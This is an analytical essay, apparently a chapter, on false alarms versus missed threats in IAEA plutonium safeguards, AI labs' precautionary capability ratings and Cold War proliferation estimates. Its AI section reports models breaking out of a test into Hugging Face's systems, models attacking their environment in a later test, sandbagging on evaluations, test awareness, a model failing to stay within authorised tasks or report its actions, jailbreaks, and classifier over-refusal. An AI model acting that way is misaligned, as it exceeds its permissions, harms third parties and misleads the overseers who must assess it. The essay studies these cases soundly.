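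In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this calculation to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports Miller's result. With a measurement error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

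Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year and that s is about 75 kg. The table shows what happens if the agency moves the alarm level while s stays the same.

| False-alarm rate | Alarm sounds if the shortfall exceeds | Chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion | Diversion detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 174 kg | 1.3% | 297 kg |
| 5% | 123 kg | 6% | 246 kg |
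| 20% | 63 kg | 23% | 186 kg |
| 50% | 0 kg | 54% | 123 kg |
| 94% | −115 kg (a surplus) | 95% | 8 kg |

At every alarm threshold, the chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion is only slightly higher than the chance of a false alarm. To detect such a diversion 95% of the time, inspectors would have to raise the alarm even when the plant appeared to have 100 kg more plutonium than its books showed.

Lyman argues that the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports have done since the September 11 attacks. At a plant this size, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would catch more 8 kg diversions, but almost entirely because inspectors would sound the alarm more often whether or not anything was missing. Moving the threshold cannot replace better measurement, and the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 75 kg to about 2.4 kg to detect an 8 kg diversion with 95% probability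 and a 5% false-alarm rate.

There has been little sign of such an improvement. The 1% error is an IAEA standard for what reprocessing plants should achieve in normal operation. It dates from the 1970s and is still in the 2022 glossary. A plant may do better than the standard, but Lyman found no report claiming that Rokkasho could meet the agency's detection goals.

Another solution is to account for the plutonium more often, so that less passes through the plant between checks. If Rokkasho did this every week, about 144 kg would pass through between checks. A 1% error would then be 1.4 kg, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. However, a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to measure much of the material while it was still moving through the pipes and tanks, where it is harder to measure accurately.

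Weekly tests would also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a plant with no missing material would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A thief who took 150 grams a week could remove nearly 8 kg in a year without causing a noticeable shortfall in any one week. Adding up the weekly results would help reveal this if the measurement errors were random, but a badly calibrated instrument can make the same error every week.

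According to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, the agency's advisers recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The agency acknowledged that it could not meet this standard for one significant quantity, and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect rather than on a decision about how large a loss was acceptable. At Rokkasho that goal would have been Miller's figure of 246 kg. Lyman notes that the goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, possibly either to raise standards or to hide an embarrassing figure.

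### What follows an alarm

After an alarm, inspectors look for mistakes in the records, measure again, take more samples and ask the operator to explain the shortfall. The 2001 glossary classifies an inconsistency as a "discrepancy", and as a "possible anomaly" if it involves at least one significant quantity. If the government's explanations are inadequate, the agency can consult the government and carry out a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections do not cover. An unresolved case can then go to the agency's Board of Governors, which can demand action from the government and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

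A first false alarm therefore usually does little harm, and under the threshold formula a step that does little harm makes sense even when a diversion is very unlikely. Suppose one of 1,000 plants has lost 3.3s of material. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate will flag about 50 plants that have lost nothing, and probably the one that has. About 98% of the alarms are false, which would be intolerable if each led to a public accusation. But if inspectors measure the flagged plants again, with independent errors and the same error rates, only two or three plants that have lost nothing will fail both tests.

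The chance of catching the guilty plant falls from 95% to 90%, because it now has two chances to pass. The second test also helps much less if it repeats the errors of the first, for example because both use the same faulty instrument.

Some alarms are expensive to resolve. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that used it to make reactor fuel. The operator thought the plutonium was stuck in the equipment, but its measurements of such deposits had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, made the dispute public.

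The clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the missing amount to less than 10 kg. Most of the apparent loss had been a false alarm, though the remaining uncertainty could still have hidden a significant quantity.

The delay would have mattered more if somebody had stolen the plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because it estimates that turning plutonium oxide into metal parts for a bomb takes one to three weeks. The dispute at Tokai took more than two years to resolve even after it became public. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, reported an unacceptable shortfall at France's Cadarache plant in 2002 and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. Checking before accusing anyone limits the harm from false alarms, but it also gives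 a real thief more time to make a bomb.

The accounts can also fail to detect a very large loss for months. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak began in 2004, and nobody noticed the missing material for eight months, until March 2005. The operator and Euratom had said in 2001 that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The accounting staff found the first sign of the leak, before any of the safety instruments detected it. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but a system that takes eight months to detect a loss of more than 20 significant quantities would be a poor defence against theft.

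Alarms cost plant operators money because they have to stop work to investigate. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detectors. This cry-wolf effect would lower the actual detection rate.

The rules also protect operators. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that the standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear activities, and that the agency's statute requires it to promote nuclear energy. The slides present this as a reason to expect little from inspections. These obligations may explain why the agency has not demanded more frequent shutdowns, but a stricter agency would still face the same measurement error.

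Lyman therefore goes further than asking for more alarms. He thinks a single stolen bomb would be so catastrophic that the world should tolerate no diversion at all, and that if inspectors cannot guarantee this, nobody should claim that large plutonium plants are safe from misuse. A government that accepted his argument could refuse to build such plants, which would avoid both false alarms and missed diversions but forgo the fuel the plants would have produced. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, asks instead for firmer and more predictable enforcement by the Security Council, which would give detection greater consequences without making it more likely.

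### Sites that nobody has declared

All these rates apply to material and plants that governments have declared. After the surprise in Iraq in 1991, the agency sought wider access and more information about undeclared ones, including through the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement.

No comparable detection probability exists for secret sites. Listner, Canty and colleagues call estimating one "an unsolved task" in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. A secret plant could be anywhere in a country, and it is not clear which signs would reveal it.

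They suggest several ways to produce a figure, none of them satisfactory. Inspectors could assume the same 90% detection rate as at declared plants, but they would have almost no way to check it. Past cases of cheating provide real data, but there are few. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, needs an initial probability that each country is cheating. Treating countries equally would mean giving them all the same initial probability, which is unrealistic.

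In their model of inspections, an undetected violation is the inspectorate's worst outcome, followed by a detected violation and then a false alarm. This ranking doesn't determine an error-cost ratio, because the model allows any values that keep the same order.

The lack of a figure also affects declared plants. Under its older criteria, the agency assumed that any country might have the secret facilities needed to turn diverted material into a bomb. Since the early 2000s it has increasingly planned inspections for each country individually, with targets such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. Where the agency has found no sign of secret nuclear activities, it can reduce some checks at declared plants.

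Kuperman and colleagues welcome the less predictable inspections that came with this change, but they object to weaker checks at declared plants. The reduction is safe only if inspectors would find any secret plant and if nobody could send stolen material to another country for processing. In response to concerns about the new approach, the IAEA (2014) said that accountancy would "remain at the core of safeguards implementation". Even so, where the agency reduces its checks, it accepts a lower detection probability, which it can calculate, because it trusts a conclusion whose error rate nobody knows.

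## AI developers: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

The IAEA can set its error rates in advance because it knows what it is measuring and roughly how much of it would make a bomb. AI developers have no comparable measure of danger. A model may answer test questions about viruses better than most biologists and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore sometimes put stronger safeguards on a model without establishing that the model needed them.

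Both companies have defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model must have stronger safeguards. Under a rule-out standard, a developer applies those safeguards unless tests show that the model is clearly below the threshold. If the developer instead waited for proof of danger, the model would go without them while the tests were inconclusive.

### Claude Opus 4

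The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 included such a rule. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic promised to check whether each notably stronger model was unlikely to reach this threshold. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", move the model from its basic protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to the stricter ASL-3, and confirm that the model did not need anything stricter.

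Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and because some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. The system card, a technical report published with the model, described a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

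None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, since a person who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Anthropic said it was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3, and that such judgements take longer as models get closer to a threshold.

In 2002, American analysts wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons and, when they did not get it, reported that Iraq had them. Anthropic similarly wanted proof that its model posed no danger but, when it did not get it, told the public that the danger was unproven. It used the lack of proof to decide what to do, but did not treat it as a finding that the model was dangerous.

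The rule did not require stricter safeguards for every model. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because the model had improved only modestly on the weapons tests and had not come near the threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily infer from the Opus 4 decision how Anthropic weighed the two errors. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided that its next flagship model would have the stricter safeguards, whether or not it had determined by then that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected to improve them through use. A company that values this experience might apply safeguards at a probability of danger that would otherwise be too low to justify them. The policy also put no number on "unlikely", so outsiders cannot work out a decision threshold from it.

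### What the safeguards did and what they cost

Some of the ASL-3 measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. For example, it required two people to approve any access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to copy the weights because the file is so large.

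Other measures made it harder for users to get help with weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's refusals. It paid outsiders to find them and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of learning of a new one. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, because its advisers thought the danger came from long, repeated help with difficult work.

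Anthropic said the classifiers would inevitably block some legitimate requests, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It described the extra computation as moderate. The announcement gave no figures for either effect, but Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had reported in a January 2025 paper that an earlier version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

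The classifiers add about one refusal per 260 requests, and serious attempts to make a weapon are far rarer than that. If they accounted for one request in a million, the classifiers would block about 3,800 harmless requests for every dangerous one. As with nuclear inspections, this is tolerable because each false alarm usually does little harm. The harm falls unevenly, though, because most customers would never notice the classifiers while a vaccine researcher might be blocked every day.

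Anthropic therefore let vetted organisations bypass some of the classifiers. The same question is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, so checking who is asking helps distinguish legitimate requests from dangerous ones, provided attackers cannot pass the checks.

Anthropic could also remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. No public finding seems to have settled that question. Anthropic kept its later flagship models under ASL-3, and when it replaced the policy in February 2026, it still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high.

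Slower studies might have resolved whether the danger was real, but by the time they produced results, developers had released more capable models. A precaution that stays in place until someone rules out the danger is therefore harder to lift than to adopt.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

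The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how much help an ordinary customer could get from them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

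The models were much less useful for assembling DNA because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

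The trial was too small to prove that the precautions on Opus 4 were a false alarm. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people completed it that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success.

A person might have thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. If AI made no difference, the trial would correctly find nothing significant about 95% of the time. After learning only that the result was not significant, this person should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, which is a small change for such an expensive experiment.

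The interval around the pooled estimate includes both the possibility that AI makes a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed and the possibility that it makes a novice 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's threshold refers to "significant" help without giving a number. Whether the upper figure would be significant depends on how many people are trying to make a weapon and how much damage one of them could do.

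The trial does count against the most alarming view of the mid-2025 models. Effects much larger than 2.6-fold now look unlikely for this kind of task, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted far more success than either group in the trial achieved. The result also suggests that the written-plan trial in the Opus 4 system card overstated how much the model would help someone doing laboratory work.

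The trial's results may not hold for later models. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only six weeks into the trial and never used a model released after August 2025. People may also have become better at getting help from AI since the trial. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The trial left out some of the work a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with that work than with the tasks the trial tested. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

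### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model's dangerous abilities as High or Critical when they reach set thresholds. It does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs adequate safeguards even during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Both decisions followed the same reasoning as Anthropic's.

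| Model | Hazard | First judgement | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biological and other weapons | Threshold not ruled out | No public finding either way |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology | High as a precaution | OpenAI found that later models met the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyberattacks | High as a precaution | OpenAI found that later models met the threshold |
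| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Cyberattacks | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI rated it Critical 25 days later |

The later findings do not show that the first models treated as High belonged in that category, but they suggest that, at worst, OpenAI introduced the safeguards early, since it would soon have needed them anyway.

GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the four whose developer later published a firm answer about the same model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based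 on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

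OpenAI both issued the warning and confirmed it, so independent evidence is valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Astra on its hardest simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access to the internal network than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The institute also noted that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace its defenders. The test is therefore stronger evidence of Astra's large advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol than of what Astra could do to a real company.

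The precautions had significant drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

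Only part of this cost was due to the uncertainty about Astra. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident in July, in which other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems, and it did not say how much of the cost came from each.

### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and the charge of crying wolf

Critics accused AI developers of raising false alarms well before these policies existed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two computer science graduates published a similar model that they had trained, and in November OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

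GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, since the harms OpenAI feared did not follow its release. But OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment and had not claimed to be sure of the danger. The main drawback was that researchers waited about nine months for the full model. The AI-written spam and fake news that OpenAI feared did become common some years later, when much better models were available. OpenAI had underestimated how good a model would have to be to cause these harms.

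In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Critics called the announcement marketing, and some compared it with GPT-2. They had reason to be suspicious, because calling a product too dangerous for general sale also tells investors that it is powerful.

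Some critics also doubted the claim itself. Researchers at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when shown the relevant code. This suggests that Mythos Preview was less unusual than Anthropic implied, but it does not show that the small models could have done the same work, because much of the difficulty lies in finding that code among millions of lines.

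The UK AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, though an accurate warning can also be good publicity.

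Whether Anthropic should have restricted the model is a separate question, because a tool that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla has since released fixes for many of them.

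An attacker could have used the same flaws, which supports the warnings about such models. But a software company without access to the model would have had less chance of finding them, which is a drawback of restricting access. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This reduces the drawback more for large, established organisations than for the independent researchers and small firms that have trouble getting approval.

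The warning about GPT-2 may have made people more sceptical of the one about Mythos Preview, although this cry-wolf effect is as hard to isolate here as it was after Iraq. Both warnings came from companies with a commercial interest in being believed, which alone could explain much of the doubt.

### Tests that understate ability

False alarms by AI developers attract public criticism, but a dangerous capability they miss may go unnoticed until somebody uses it to cause harm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how such misses can happen. Outside testers often can only send a model questions and read its answers. If the model's safeguards are on, it may refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered, and the testers may underestimate its capabilities. Testers also have little time.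 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should give testers more time, more information and, in some cases, access to the model's internal workings. This would reduce both kinds of error, because testers could find more hidden dangers and could discover false alarms by repeating tests that had suggested a danger. These changes would also increase the risk that somebody leaks the company's secrets or misuses an unprotected model, but they argue that other industries have found ways to manage such risks.

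SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outsiders can find even in a short time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the successor to GPT-6 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities, but an early version running without its separate classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along, so customers probably could not have exploited the gap. But that protection had depended almost entirely on the classifiers, with little else to block the requests if the classifiers failed.

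Models may also deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of a set of five models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The second team's most effective method was to train a model briefly on correct answers and see whether its scores rose. This revealed the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it could produce false alarms.

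The researchers had built these sandbaggers themselves, so the experiment shows that concealment would be hard to detect, but not that commercial models conceal anything. There is some reason for concern about commercial models, though. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that its scores on some of the biology tests fell slightly. He worries that it might be holding back, but he offers no direct evidence of this, and the model may just be a little worse at those tasks.

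Sandbagging would be a serious problem for the rule-out standard, which protects only against uncertainty the developer knows about. If a model's scores are low because it recognised the test, the developer may confidently rule out an ability the model has, and the safeguards will never come into force.

But someone who sees danger in a high score and concealment in every low one is repeating Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detectors. It is better to look for evidence that would distinguish a weak model from one that is performing below its ability. The brief training on correct answers is an imperfect way to do this.

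### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to attack software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own models were probably responsible.

This was a missed threat, but not simply because a test understated the models' ability. OpenAI already considered its best models highly capable at cyberattacks and was measuring that ability when the incident happened. It misjudged what the models would do during the test and how well its systems would contain them. OpenAI later said it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored all the work in which models could use tools.

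OpenAI's thresholds may have contributed to this. Until September, the company had not rated any model Critical, the only rating for which its framework explicitly required safeguards during development as well as before release. The policy was mainly meant to protect the public from released models, but this harm came from a test of an unreleased one. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack.

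Testers have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because otherwise the model may refuse the task and appear less capable than it is. Switching them off reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability but can make the test itself more dangerous, so the developer needs stronger isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident that gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but it may also have recognised the test. Mowshowitz describes it as already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without showing it.

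### The position in December 2026

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had only recently resumed by mid-November, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

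On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI, a rating it had not given to a released model before. OpenAI presented these ratings as findings, not precautions. The independent evidence is stronger for cybersecurity, where Astra completed the UK institute's simulation in all 12 attempts, with the same set-up error as before. For biology, nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

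The Critical rating is still debatable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But neither model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. A sceptic could say that a model with those results is not yet Critical. OpenAI could answer that its definition requires success against many well-protected systems, not all of them.

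OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity requests. It acknowledges that this limits some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra, which they replaced, even for permitted security work. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many attacks the restrictions prevent.

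## Which error was more common, and how institutions weighted it

Most of the weapons cases discussed so far are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often assessors err or in which direction. Measuring that requires collecting every estimate of a certain type, including the unremarkable ones, and comparing each with what happened. Several researchers have done this for the spread of nuclear weapons, and their results seem to contradict one another.

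### Bollfrass's count

The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass spent several years collecting Cold War intelligence estimates from government archives. His study *The Half-Lives of Others* covers American, British, East German and several other European agencies, and concentrates on their estimates of the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani nuclear programmes.

He summarised the results in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. American and British estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time", while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He called the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception.

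Poor sources do not explain all the continental errors. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, was spectacularly successful at collecting secrets about West Germany. But its analysts had to interpret them through official ideology, and Bollfrass says in *Blinded by Belief* that this distorted their picture of West German nuclear ambitions.

The Good Authority article doesn't give the number of estimates behind its percentages or the rule for calling one correct. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, is more explicit about a smaller set of American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only complete analyses of how close the country was to having nuclear weapons, written for senior officials and issued in the name of an agency or another government body. He left out public statements and the vast majority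 of routine reports. He then compared each estimate with what historians now know and described its accuracy in words rather than scoring it.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but gave ministers false reassurance. In 1979 and 1980 British analysts found no evidence that Argentina intended to build a bomb. Bollfrass considers this fair, because Argentina probably never intended to, but the analysts had missed a secret enrichment plant. He calls the American assessments of Argentina in the 1970s accurate in one passage but refers to their "systematic" overestimation in another.

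The ten-to-one ratio is more fragile than the accuracy figure because it depends on a small number of errors. In a hypothetical set of 275 estimates with 22 errors, that ratio would mean 20 underestimates and two overestimates. Reclassifying two of the underestimates as overestimates would cut it to 4.5 to one.

### Predictions of new nuclear states

Jonas Schneider reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a chapter of Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020). He examined 12 declassified American estimates of nuclear proliferation written between 1957 and 1991. Eight strongly overestimated the number of states that would seek or acquire the bomb in the period covered, usually ten years. Three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out. He counted only firm predictions, such as that a state "will" or "is likely to" build nuclear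 weapons, and ignored statements that it "could" or "might".

A State Department forecast of May 1957, described by the Wilson Center, is an example of overprediction. It correctly predicted that France would have nuclear weapons within ten years, but it also predicted that Sweden and West Germany would, and neither ever built any.

Schneider thinks the agencies overpredicted because they knew much more about reactors than about leaders' intentions, and treated the ability to build a bomb as a sign of wanting one. In 1974 they had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans, but still thought it would probably have a bomb by the mid-1980s. An official review in 1985 similarly criticized such projections for giving the spread of nuclear weapons "an air of technological inevitability".

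These forecasts might have been reasonable when the agencies made them, if American pressure later stopped some states from building the bomb. Schneider reports that allowing for this does not change his results, though nobody can observe what those states would have done without the pressure.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, assessed individual statements instead of whole documents. He took 199 testable statements about countries' nuclear intentions from American estimates written between 1957 and 1966. He counted a statement as correct if it gave more than a 50% chance to something that happened, or less than a 50% chance to something that did not. Nearly 80% were correct, but the agencies did far better in the 1960s than in the 1950s.

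The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* has the figures needed to calculate both error rates. In 1957 and 1958, the agencies were right in 14 of the 18 cases where the threat was real, but raised a false alarm in 18 of the 25 where it was not. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 43 of the 56 real cases and raised a false alarm in only 8 of the other 100. The hit rate stayed at about 77%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 72% to 8%.

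The agencies' d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told true cases from false ones, rose from about 0.2, which is close to guessing, to about 2.1. If they had reduced their false alarms only by raising their threshold, their hit rate would have fallen to about 11%. These numbers are rough because the same countries appear repeatedly, with West Germany and Japan accounting for 20 statements each. But the change is far too large to be explained only by the agencies trading one error for the other.

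Miller believes the agencies learned from their early failures, and Schneider describes how this may have happened. Internal reviewers of the 1958 estimate complained that officials abroad were reporting too little about the politics of nuclear decisions, and the State Department then asked its diplomats for more. By 1960 the agencies could say with confidence that neither West Germany nor Sweden planned to build nuclear weapons. Satellites cannot explain much of the improvement, because the largest gains came in estimates of American allies, while the new Corona satellites were photographing nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel.

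### Why the counts disagree

Miller rates the national estimate of 1974 as 89% correct, while Schneider regards it as alarmist. Both can be right, because most countries never seek nuclear weapons, so an agency can be right about nearly all of them and still exaggerate how many will build them. Suppose an estimate predicts that three of 20 countries will build the bomb, but only one country does, and it is one of the three. The estimate is right about 18 of the 20 countries, or 90%, but it predicted three times as many new nuclear states as there were.

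Bollfrass also counts judgements about what a known programme could do at the time, and agencies usually got these right. Schneider counts only forecasts of what states would do over several years, and these depend on decisions leaders may not yet have made. American analysts could therefore underestimate how fast Pakistan was progressing towards a bomb while wrongly expecting Sweden to want one.

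The choice of period matters too, as it did for Wohlstetter's missile counts. Bollfrass's ratio of ten misses to one false alarm covers the 1960s onward, but 18 of the 26 false alarms in Miller's data come from 1957 and 1958. From 1960 to 1966, Miller's data contain 13 misses and 8 false alarms. Schneider found slight underestimates in three of the five estimates from the 1960s. All three researchers roughly agree that underestimation was more common in that decade, but Miller's and Schneider's figures are far from a ten-to-one ratio.

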